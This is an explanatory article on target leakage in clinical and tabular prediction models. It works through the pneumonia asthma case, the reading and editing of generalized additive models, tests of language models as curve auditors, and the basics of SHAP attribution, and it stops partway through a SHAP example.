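# Finding target leakage in clinical and tabular prediction models with glass-box models and SHAP

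## What target leakage is

Target leakage, which many medical writers call label leakage, occurs when a prediction model learns from information that reveals the outcome and would not legitimately be available when the prediction is needed. Such a model looks accurate during development but performs badly or is useless in practice. Medicine is especially prone to this problem because, by the time a researcher opens a hospital database, it contains each patient's full record, including the outcome. Target leakage has also occurred in companies and data-mining competitions.

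### A model of death in hospital

A tabular prediction model predicts an outcome from data in a table. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built one from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to demonstrate target leakage. Each row was one of 422,534 hospital admissions, which came from 180,640 patients. The input columns, called features, were diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing. Another column held the label, which is the outcome to predict. Here it was whether the patient died before leaving hospital, which happened in 8,417 admissions (2.0%). A training algorithm uses rows like these to find a formula that turns the codes into a risk score.

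The usual measure of such a score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Ramadan and colleagues' simplest model, a logistic regression, reached 0.976, meaning that it would rank a random admission that ended in death above a random one that did not about 976 times in 1,000. The model had no vital signs, laboratory results or medication records, yet it outperformed published models that had much more of the same hospital's data.

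Whether a feature leaks the target depends on the prediction time, the moment in real use when the model must give its answer. Ramadan and colleagues imagine a patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain. Doctors then diagnose appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock, the heart stops several days later, and the patient dies. If the hospital wants a risk score on the first day, the model can use only the abdominal pain. But the archived row for the same admission also contains codes for the shock and the cardiac arrest, because coders finalize the list only after discharge. A model trained on archived rows therefore learns to predict death from codes that describe it.

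### Legitimacy and the time rule

The standard definition comes from Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, an extended version of a 2011 conference paper. They define leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether a feature is legitimate does not depend on how strongly it predicts the outcome. Legitimacy is also not a fixed property of a column. For example, a palliative-care code from the current admission is illegitimate in a model of death during that admission, but the same code from an admission two years earlier may be a fair input, provided that nobody has revised it since.

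For most problems, Kaufman and colleagues use the rule that no input may come from after the prediction, which later writers call "no time machine." A feature whose value becomes available at time *a* is admissible for a row with prediction time *t* only if *a* ≤ *t*. They pair this rule with what they call learn-predict separation, in which the modeler decides which observations are legitimate for each prediction before the learning algorithm sees the data.

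In this rule, *a* is the time at which the value reached the database, not the time of the event it describes. *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, by Ghani, Walsh and Wang, describes events that appear in the database a week, a month or a year after they happen. The finished data set includes these events as if they had been known at the time, but a model in live use would not have them yet. The problem is especially easy to miss with hospital diagnosis codes, many of which carry a flag for conditions "present on admission". Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders assign the flag after they have assigned the codes, so it doesn't show which codes a model could have used on the first day. They advise developers to rely on the time at which the record system stored each value.

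### Why the time rule is not enough in health care

A model that predicts death in intensive care might be run just as staff disconnect a patient's ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw treatment. Every input precedes the death, so the time rule is satisfied, and the prediction will be excellent but useless. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives this as an example of a model detecting what the staff already know. It suggests changing the label, for instance by counting contact with palliative care as part of the outcome, so that the predicted event comes early enough that a warning could still matter.

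Clinical records contain many milder forms of target leakage because the people who write them are already reacting to the patient, and what doctors order reflects much of what they fear. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. With no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, those models came close to published benchmarks for models using the full record.

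For these reasons, Davis and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that clinical models need more nuance than the "no time machine" rule provides. They propose judging a feature by the cadence, perspective and applicability of the prediction, and accept that some leakage is appropriate. Cases from other work illustrate these three terms.

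Cadence is when and how often the model makes a prediction. Take sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an antibiotic order placed at noon on the second day. If the model runs once, at arrival, the time rule excludes the order because it lies in the future. If the model runs every hour, the order becomes an admissible input just after noon, when a doctor evidently already suspects infection. The sepsis tool that the records company Epic released to American hospitals used antibiotics as a feature, according to *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning. Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation of an early version of Epic's model that found an AUROC of 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators dropped predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning, the AUROC fell to 0.47,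 slightly worse than guessing. Under a similar restriction, the AUROC of an updated version changed little, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to one of 0.80–0.90. The effect can be large or small, so one has to measure it for each model. The drop is only a rough guide, because excluding later predictions also changes which patients and moments remain in the comparison.

Perspective is the standpoint of a prediction, above all whether the model forecasts a future state or classifies a present one. Doctors define chronic kidney disease partly by laboratory measures of kidney function. A review of the field, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found many studies that used such measures as inputs to a model that classified whether the patient had the disease. That can be a sensible way to automate classification, but even a high score is not evidence that the model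 can predict the disease before it develops.

Applicability concerns the patients the prediction is meant for. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) discusses a hypertension model that had blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. A new, undiagnosed patient won't be taking these drugs. The prescription may well predate the prediction, but the feature still helps only with patients who already take the drugs and so hardly need a prediction.

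Researchers disagree about whether to call all of this leakage. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, count fever and a racing pulse as a subtle leak if they were recorded when sepsis was clinically obvious but not yet formally labeled. Yang and colleagues use the word only for information that arrives too late, and treat traces of clinical judgment in correctly timed data as a separate problem. One advantage of the narrower usage is that a reliable timestamp can settle a dispute over late information, whereas resolving a dispute over an antibiotic order depends on what the hospital wants the model for.

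### Three faults that are easy to confuse

An outcome proxy is an input that is a consequence, record or part of the outcome. The code for brain death in a model of hospital death is a blatant one. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, give a less obvious example. Radiologists label a set of images as diseased or healthy and, while doing so, jot down the size and location of each abnormality. Notes like these predict the label very well, and they will not exist in use, since the point of the model is to spare the radiologist that work. (Sasse and colleagues call this feature-to-target leakage and reserve "target leakage" for procedures that use the label itself when predicting, so the literature's terms need some care.)

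An outcome proxy is a column in the table, so a feature-by-feature audit can in principle reveal it. If the model relies on that column, a suitable audit will give it weight, and a reader who knows the hospital can ask how its values got there. Recognizing the column as a proxy is harder. Ghani and colleagues observe that near-perfect performance exposes a near-perfect proxy. A looser proxy raises performance by an amount that might pass for good modeling. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this class of error, arguing that judging whether a feature is legitimate takes domain knowledge and depends heavily on the problem.

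Train–test contamination is a procedural error in which information crosses between the training data and the test set, the data that developers hold back to score the finished model. Duplicate records may fall in both sets, or the developer may fill in missing values using averages computed over all the rows. A model that only looks up the most similar training row will score perfectly on test rows that duplicate training rows. Lasko and colleagues recount that CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, at first used data split by image rather than by patient, so images of one person could appear in both sets. Inspecting a model feature by feature will generally not reveal contamination, because every column may be legitimate and every learned effect medically plausible even though the reported score is wrong. To find it, someone has to read the code and search the data for duplicates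 and for patients who appear in both sets.

The third fault, treatment confounding, is not strictly leakage. It is a pattern that exists in the data only because some patients were treated differently. For example, asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients because those with asthma received more intensive care. Doctors know about a patient's asthma at admission, so the input is available in time for the prediction. Lasko and colleagues say the error was in the question, because the model estimated survival under usual hospital care but its users wanted to know who would survive if sent home. Yang and colleagues also class the effect of treatment on outcomes as a causal issue rather than leakage.

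A feature-by-feature audit can reveal treatment confounding, which is sometimes obvious because the effect contradicts medical knowledge. But the audit doesn't show what caused the effect. A surprising dip in risk might come from treatment, biology or a quirk of coding, and each needs a different fix. Although deleting a leaked column removes the leak, deleting asthma from the pneumonia model would not remove the confounding. The model would still predict risk given the treatment patients received, rather than their risk without it, and would have less information to use.

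### Why a held-out test set does not expose an outcome proxy

A held-out test is the standard protection against overfitting, in which a model memorizes chance patterns in its training rows. It doesn't expose an outcome proxy, because the test rows come from the same database, with the same columns filled in at the same late stage, so the proxy predicts the outcome just as well there.

Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Let a test set contain 100 admissions that ended in death and 4,900 that did not, and let the model use a single feature, a palliative-care code. The code appears in 60 of the deaths and in 49 of the survivals. There are 490,000 ways to pair a death with a survival:

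| Pair | Number of pairs | Credit toward AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the death has the code | 291,060 | 291,060 |
| Both or neither have it (a tie) | 196,980 | 98,490 |
| Only the survival has the code | 1,960 | 0 |
| Total | 490,000 | 389,550 |

This one column gives an AUROC of 389,550 divided by 490,000, or 0.795. If the code is equally common in the training rows, the training AUROC is also 0.795, and the close agreement looks reassuring. But on the first day of each stay, before anyone has entered the code, the model gives every patient the same score. Every pair is then a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

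Stricter splitting does not reveal target leakage. Ramadan and colleagues divided their admissions by date and removed from the test set any patient who also had an admission in the training set, and their model still scored 0.976 on the test set. The hypertension model also had a very high AUROC on unseen data from the following year, which looks like an even harder test. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) credited its developers with following good prediction protocols, then explained that leakage was a major flaw in the work. Testing on records from a second hospital would not help either if its coders also completed them after discharge. To reveal the leakage, a test must use rows as they stood at the prediction time, but many archives, including the one Ramadan and colleagues used, keep only the final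 codes.

The remaining option is to inspect the model itself, which auditors do in two ways. Some train a glass-box model, which a person can read in full, such as a list of rules or a sum of curves, one for each feature. Others take a black-box model, such as a combination of hundreds of decision trees, and compute attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input contributed to an output. The most familiar attributions are SHAP values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Either way, the auditor learns which columns the model relies on, but must still find out who filled in each one and when.

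## Reading a glass-box model: the pneumonia case

The standard example of auditing a model by reading it comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of the project's models contained a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The cause was treatment confounding rather than target leakage, but an auditor would read a glass-box model the same way to look for a leaked column. Two decades later, researchers fitted a more accurate glass-box model to the same patients and found other odd patterns that the first team had missed.

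### How an additive model arrives at a risk

The later model was a generalized additive model, which gives every feature its own curve, called a shape function, and adds up the heights of the curves at a patient's values. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also has terms for pairs of features:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

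For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, E[*y*] is the probability *p* of death, and *g* converts it to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The constant β₀ is the baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which a reader can view as a heat map. Caruana and colleagues shift every term to average zero over the training patients, so a positive value raises a patient's risk relative to the baseline and a negative one lowers it.

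Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, which is close to the death rate in the pneumonia data. Its log-odds are ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.197. Adding a term of +1 gives −1.197, which converts back to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.197), or about 23%. Adding a term of −0.3 instead gives −2.497, or about 7.6%. The same term changes the risk by different amounts for different patients. For someone whose other values already put the risk at 50%, a term of −0.3 lowers it to about 43%, a drop of 7 percentage points instead of 2.4.

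The example below adds up the terms for an 86-year-old with asthma and a temperature above 41.5°C. The age and fever values are roughly those of the published pneumonia model. The asthma value is made up because Caruana and colleagues show that term only as a graph.

| Step | Term | Running log-odds | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.847 | 30.0% |
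| History of asthma | −0.30 | −1.147 | 24.1% |

These numbers are the model's own calculation, so an auditor can read them straight off without computing attributions.

### How boosted trees draw the curves

Statisticians traditionally fitted additive models with splines, which are smooth curves. Caruana and colleagues used boosted trees instead. The open-source library InterpretML includes a model of this type, called the explainable boosting machine.

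Training starts with every patient at the baseline. The algorithm takes one feature, say age, and grows a very small decision tree that splits only on age, choosing the splits that best account for the current errors. If patients over 85 die more often than their scores imply, the tree splits at 85 and raises their scores by a small fraction of the gap. The algorithm then moves to the next feature, works on the remaining errors, and cycles through all the features many times. Since each tree uses one feature, all the trees for age add up to a single step function of age, which is flat between split points and can jump at any of them.

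To reduce overfitting, Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The spread among the 100 versions gave them error bars for each curve. The algorithm adds pairs of features last. It ranks all possible pairs by how well they explain the errors left by the single-feature curves, and keeps a number chosen by cross-validation. The pneumonia data have 46 features and so 1,035 possible pairs. The final model kept ten of these, for a total of 56 terms, few enough for a person to look at every one.

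### The asthma rule

The Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's data, which came from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. One program generated a large set of if–then rules, and a second chose a subset, with a heavy penalty for calling a patient low-risk who then died. One rule in the paper predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. At one setting, the chosen rules put 1,419 test patients (32.6%) in the low-risk group, and 14 of them died.

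The asthma rule is not among the printed examples, but Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it in later accounts. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), he says the rule learner produced it one night and the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. They considered asthma a serious risk, so they supposed that pneumonia patients with asthma had gone straight into the hospital, possibly into intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner. Quick, aggressive care had then brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

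The 2015 paper describes direct admission to intensive care as usual for these patients, whereas the 2017 account qualifies this with "probably" and "possibly." Neither reports a check against the records, so the explanation remains a good clinical guess, although nearly everyone has accepted it.

Ambrosino and colleagues had described the general problem without mentioning asthma. Every patient in the database was an inpatient, so a model trained on it could only learn to predict who survives in the hospital. Using the model to decide whom to send home assumes that patients with a very low death rate in the hospital would do as well at home. If the doctors were right, that assumption fails for people with asthma.

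The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that on one pneumonia data set a network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the Pittsburgh project's 14,199 patients the lead was only about 0.02, and by another measure it almost disappeared. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) had eight methods each pick a given share of these patients as likely survivors, then compared the fraction of those picked who had died. For shares between 10% and 60%, these error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The search for accuracy still went on, and in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) argue that even better modeling methods would be of great practical value.

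The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the network surely had too. The team could have fixed that one problem, for instance by retraining without the asthma column, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma effect, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

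People reading rules made the first catch in this case. SHAP played no part, since Lundberg and Lee introduced it only in 2017.

### What the 2015 model added

Caruana and colleagues kept the original division into training and test patients. Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) had died. The additive model reached an AUROC of 0.857 with pairwise interactions and 0.854 without them, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but using a model that people could read did not reduce accuracy on this data.

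The asthma term was negative again. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which the team in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and get more of it. They said they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. In his 2017 account, Caruana adds heart disease to the list and presents the explanation as an assumption.

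The chest pain term may have a simpler explanation. Cooper and colleagues list what appears to be the same column as "pleuritic chest pain," which is pain on breathing in and a common symptom of pneumonia itself. If that is what the column holds, the low risk may reflect a certain type of pneumonia or younger patients, and have little to do with earlier heart trouble or prompt care. The curve looks the same either way, so only the column's documentation can show which explanation is right.

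### How to read the curves

A reader first needs an order for examining the model's terms. If there are fewer than about 50, Caruana and colleagues recommend grouping them as doctors already do, for example into history, physical examination and laboratory results. If there are more, they sort the terms by importance, measured by the loss of AUROC when a term is removed, by how well the term predicts alone, or by its largest contribution for any patient. They found that combining these measures worked well.

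The reader can check each term for a **wrong sign**, meaning that risk moves in the opposite direction from what medicine would predict. Asthma has one, since the model associates it with lower risk. This check is good at finding treatment confounding but much weaker at finding target leakage, because an outcome proxy usually has the expected sign. For example, a palliative-care code goes with a higher risk of death.

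The size of a proxy's term is more likely to reveal it. For the invented palliative-care code that earlier gave an AUROC of 0.795, the odds of death are 60 to 49 with the code and 40 to 4,851 without it. The odds ratio is 148.5, so a model with only this feature would separate the two groups by ln 148.5 = 5.0 on the log-odds scale. The single-feature pneumonia curves that Caruana and colleagues print all use an axis from −0.4 to 1.2, so a term of 5.0 would stand out. A weaker proxy, or one of several that share the signal, might look like an ordinary strong risk factor.

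A sudden jump in risk at a specific value may reflect a rule or the way data were recorded, because bodies rarely change that abruptly. In the pneumonia model, risk steps up at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement and changes in insurance as explanations for the step at 67. They wonder whether the step at 86 arises because doctors treat the very old differently or is an artifact.

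*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives two clearer examples from intensive care records. Risk of death dips near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors step up treatment at those values. The risk also drops sharply when a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood equals 332. That value was the average, which someone had filled in for patients without a measurement. Staff tend to skip the measurement in healthier patients, so the dip at 332 reflects their decision not to measure. A model may use that decision only if staff had made it by the prediction time.

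**Values that mean "not measured."** Most patients in the pneumonia data have a blood urea nitrogen level of 0, which is implausible for this kidney test. The zero means that nobody measured the level or that staff assumed it was normal. Risk is low at zero, which Caruana and colleagues take as a sign that doctors don't order the test for patients who look well.

Heart rate is recorded as 0 for 91% of patients. Its curve is high at very low and very high rates but featureless between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues looked into this and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Patients whose heart rates fell there were apparently considered normal and given a 0.

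They describe this as a surprising discovery about the data, but Cooper and colleagues had already documented it in a 1997 paper that Caruana co-wrote. According to a note under their table of variables, the database stores a zero both for a value in the normal range and for a value missing from the medical record, with nothing to distinguish the two. In that table, normal includes any heart rate up to 124 and any urea nitrogen level up to 29. The low risk at zero may therefore simply reflect healthy kidneys. The curve was useful because it prompted someone to ask what a zero meant after the note had been forgotten for 18 years, but the answer was in the note and could not be read from the curve.

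Predicted risk falls above the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues attribute the drop to mild overfitting, because there are few patients that old and the error bars are wide. A reader who ignores the error bars will waste time on explanations for such drops, for example that centenarians are hardy.

### Repairing a term by hand

In an additive model, a person can change one curve and leave the rest alone. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, flattening one to zero does not change the overall level of risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves. The user can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or force it to rise steadily. The tool shows the effect on accuracy as the user works and records each edit and the reason for it.

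They worked with a physician to edit a model trained on the same pneumonia data. They set the asthma term to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk on that term. They call this edit conservative because the true risk is arguably higher than average. They also smoothed the step at age 86 and raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of those slightly younger. Raising the curve lowered accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 sample patients, including two survivors whom the model newly misclassified as deaths.

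Correctly repairing treatment confounding can lower a model's test score, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Asthma is associated with survival in both groups, and the edited model no longer uses that association. Wang and colleagues therefore treat test accuracy as secondary and say that an edited model should be judged by how it performs in its intended use, which they had not yet measured.

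They also edited a model for children with suspected sepsis, trained on 26,564 patients. Its label was whether a child had received treatment for sepsis, so the curves partly reflect doctors' treatment decisions. Predicted risk dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings a fever down. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that the model might miss a sick child whose temperature was in that range, and said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

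The main technical objection to such edits concerns correlated features. Suppose prompt care lowers the log-odds of death by 0.5 for people with asthma who wheeze. The trained model might assign −0.3 of this to the asthma term and −0.2 to the wheezing term. If an editor sets the asthma term to zero, the −0.2 still applies to everyone who wheezes. If the editor deletes the asthma column and retrains, the wheezing term may fall to −0.35. The model then underestimates the risk for wheezing patients without asthma as well, and it no longer has an asthma graph to inspect.

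For this reason Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, insists on keeping a suspect feature in the model during training and editing it afterwards. The feature then absorbs as much of the unwanted effect as possible before the edit removes it. Some of the effect can still remain in other features. In the pneumonia data, one feature counts how many of ten chronic conditions a patient has. Asthma is among the ten, so the count still carries part of its effect after the edit. Caruana also points out that part of an effect can move from a feature's own curve into its pair terms without changing any prediction, so an editor who flattens the curve has to check the pair terms too.

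GAM Changer helps somewhat. When the user selects part of a curve, it lists the other features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. From this list, Wang and colleagues noticed that their edit for patients over 100 would mostly affect women. The list shows which patients an edit will affect, but not how much of the unwanted effect is already in other terms.

Another question is who decides which edits to make. Wang and colleagues watched seven data scientists try the tool on a loan model, in which applicants with almost no debt scored slightly worse than those with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought the model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another participant worried about abuse: "Anyone behind the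 model can just add whatever relationship they want."

Editing the model works better for treatment confounding than for leakage. The model learned its other terms with the leaked column present, so those terms are too weak once the column's effect is removed. The usual fix for a leak is to remove the column and retrain.

### What a careful reader can still miss

The pneumonia data have a timing problem that no curve reveals. Cooper and colleagues explain that each finding is the most abnormal one from the patient's first 48 hours in the hospital. But the project's prediction time was earlier, when a doctor in the emergency department decides whether to admit the patient. Ambrosino and colleagues say that the chosen features are typically available to that doctor. The doctor can take the patient's temperature, but the value in the data may come from the second day. By the time rule, any value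 from after the admission decision is target leakage. The curves match medical expectations, with high fever and low blood pressure raising the risk, so no wrong sign or strange jump would alert a reader. The curves also don't show how much the later values raised the test scores.

Reading the model could not have exposed another fault in the 1997 comparison either, because every feature in the finished formula was legitimate. The researchers who developed the logistic regression had screened its features on all 14,199 patients, including the test set. Cooper and colleagues disclose this mild form of train–test contamination in a footnote.

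The number of terms is a more obvious limit. In the same 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict whether patients would return to the hospital within 30 days of leaving. The model used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms. Its AUROC of 0.783 was about the same as that of boosted trees without the additive restriction. Reading 4,456 graphs was impractical, so they examined the predictions for three patients and printed the six largest terms for each.

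The first patient had a predicted risk of 93%. Four of the six terms shown were counts of earlier hospital stays, and the other two were an antibiotic and a heart drug. Together they add 1.49 to the log-odds, but going from the average readmission rate of 8.91% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.95. The six terms account for less than a third of that increase, and the rest comes from thousands of terms that the paper does not show. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain the prediction. An auditor could miss a leaked column that affects only a few patients, because it would rank low in any overall list and might not affect the three patients someone happened to pick.

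Finally, the curves depend on the algorithm used to fit the model. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of additive model to ten data sets, including the pneumonia data. The average AUROCs of the four best kinds differed by less than 0.002, but their curves could differ greatly. On criminal records from Florida, one model showed no effect of race on reoffending, while another of similar accuracy showed a strong effect.

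The way an algorithm chooses features affects how it divides an effect among correlated ones. An explainable boosting machine visits every feature in turn, so correlated features tend to share the effect. Chang and colleagues also built a greedy version that always picks the feature that reduces the error most. It assigns most of the effect to a few strong features and leaves the weaker features correlated with them with nearly flat curves. A flat curve in a greedy model is therefore poor evidence that a column is harmless. If two columns leak the same information, the model may use only one of them, then switch to the other when the first is deleted and the model is retrained.

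Another cause is the kind of curve an algorithm can fit. Splines smoothed over the dips at the treatment thresholds and the drop at the imputed average, while boosted trees captured both. But the trees also produced false steps. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models put a jump at 225. Fitting two kinds of additive model and comparing them takes little effort, and a jump that appears in only one of them is less trustworthy.

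### Language models as readers

Few people will look through thousands of graphs, so some researchers have given the job to language models. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a language model could use its background knowledge to flag curves that contradict medical knowledge, offer reasons and suggest repairs. Additive models suit this because their curves can be given to the language model one at a time. As text, the whole pneumonia model was 43,592 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which was too long for the version of GPT-4 used, but the longest single curve was only 2,345 tokens.

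Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested language models' basic graph-reading skills on 31 curves. GPT-4 read the correct value in 64 of 75 attempts and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves. It recognized 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, but wrongly included 9 of 50 others, most of which nearly fit the description. The older GPT-3.5 failed at nearly all of these tasks and read only 3 of 75 values correctly.

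They then asked GPT-4 for anything surprising in the pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, another kidney measure. GPT-4 pointed out that predicted risk falls once creatinine passes about 5, although high levels usually mean worse health. It suggested there might be too few patients in that range, or that very sick patients might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful. The answer is sensible, but the researchers had chosen the curve and asked for surprises, so GPT-4's task was easier than finding the odd curve among dozens.

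A language model might also repeat medical facts from its training data without using the curve. To test for this, Bordt and colleagues took a model of survival on the Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 described the swapped curve correctly and called the result counterintuitive. Its descriptions also matched the curves when they inverted a model of iris flowers. These two examples don't measure how often GPT-4 describes altered curves correctly, and the researchers say people should treat the answers as suggestions to verify.

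Liu and Yang ran a much stricter test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (November 2026). They trained eight models on data from a large public stroke trial, two of them explainable boosting machines, and made 24 copies of the models with one planted flaw each. Some copies gave a group of patients too low a risk. In others, an established risk factor lowered the predicted risk, much as asthma did, or the risk stepped up or down at an arbitrary point. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, was not shown the models' curves. It could only submit made-up patients and receive the model's log-odds for them, which is enough to trace the curves.

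The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68. All three misses were on the same prediction model, the one with the smallest reversed risk factor. An ordinary script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had no such list, though its instructions named the three kinds of flaw.

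False alarms were the main weakness. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but smaller than the threshold of 0.25 log-odds. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs still reported at least one problem. The language model reported an average of 22.5 problems per run for explainable boosting machines and 1.5 for logistic regressions. The boosting machines' staircase curves can reveal a treatment threshold, but they also contain many small, meaningless steps, which the language model listed as problems.

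None of the planted flaws was an outcome proxy, and all 25 inputs were recorded when patients entered the trial. The test therefore doesn't show whether a language model would detect a leaked column. To do so, it would presumably need information about how each column was filled in, which querying the prediction model can't provide.

Liu and Yang also looked for relationships that medicine would not expect and checked them in patients who joined the trial later. Of the 601 relationships from the clean models, 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. A conventional regression scan produced a shorter list, of which 28% held up. Among relationships that also passed a check on the training data, 33% of those from the language model and 30% of those from the scan held up.

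## Auditing a black-box model with SHAP

A model that combines hundreds of decision trees has no curves for an auditor to read, so auditors usually use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) instead. Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as a common measure of how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It applies a 1953 result from game theory about how to share a joint payoff fairly among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

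### The Shapley formula

Suppose a model has *M* features, which together form the set *N*. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected output for a patient when only the features in the set *S* are known. With no features known, *v* is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is the patient's actual prediction. The SHAP value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

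where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*.

One way to understand the formula is to imagine revealing the patient's features one at a time. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when *i* is revealed after the features in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. A SHAP value is therefore a feature's average effect on the expected output over all possible orders.

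The order in which features are added matters when they interact. Suppose a model adds 3 to the log-odds of death only if a patient is over 80 and has a certain diagnosis code, and we compare such a patient with a younger one who doesn't have the code. If the code is added first, the prediction doesn't change until age is added, so age gets all 3 points. If age is added first, the code gets them. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 1.5.

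Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that write a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only the Shapley value formula has three properties. The contributions and the average prediction add up exactly to the model's prediction (local accuracy), and an absent feature contributes zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features, its SHAP value does not fall (consistency). Local accuracy is the most useful to an auditor. If a leaked column pushes a prediction far from the average, the SHAP values must add up to the whole difference, although that difference may be spread over many columns.

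### What it means to leave a feature out

Most models need a value in every column, so computing *v*(*S*) requires filling in the columns outside *S*. The two main ways to do this can give different results.

Marginal filling keeps the patient's values for the features in *S* and copies the remaining values from patients drawn at random from a background data set. The model scores each composite row, and *v*(*S*) is the average score. Conditional filling draws the remaining values only from patients who match this one on the features in *S*. Many papers call marginal filling interventional and conditional filling observational. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent of each other, which clinical features seldom are.

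A small invented example shows how much the choice matters. A leaked flag appears in 10% of rows, and the model gives it a weight of 4 on the log-odds scale. A second column is an exact copy of the flag, but the model ignores it. For a patient who has the flag, and leaving out the model's constant, the expected outputs are:

| What is known | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---:|---:|
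| Neither column | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The flag only | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The copy only | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Both columns | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With marginal filling, the flag gets 3.6 and the copy gets 0. With conditional filling, the copy determines the flag's value, so whichever column comes first gets 3.6 and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each column gets 1.8, even though the model never uses the copy.

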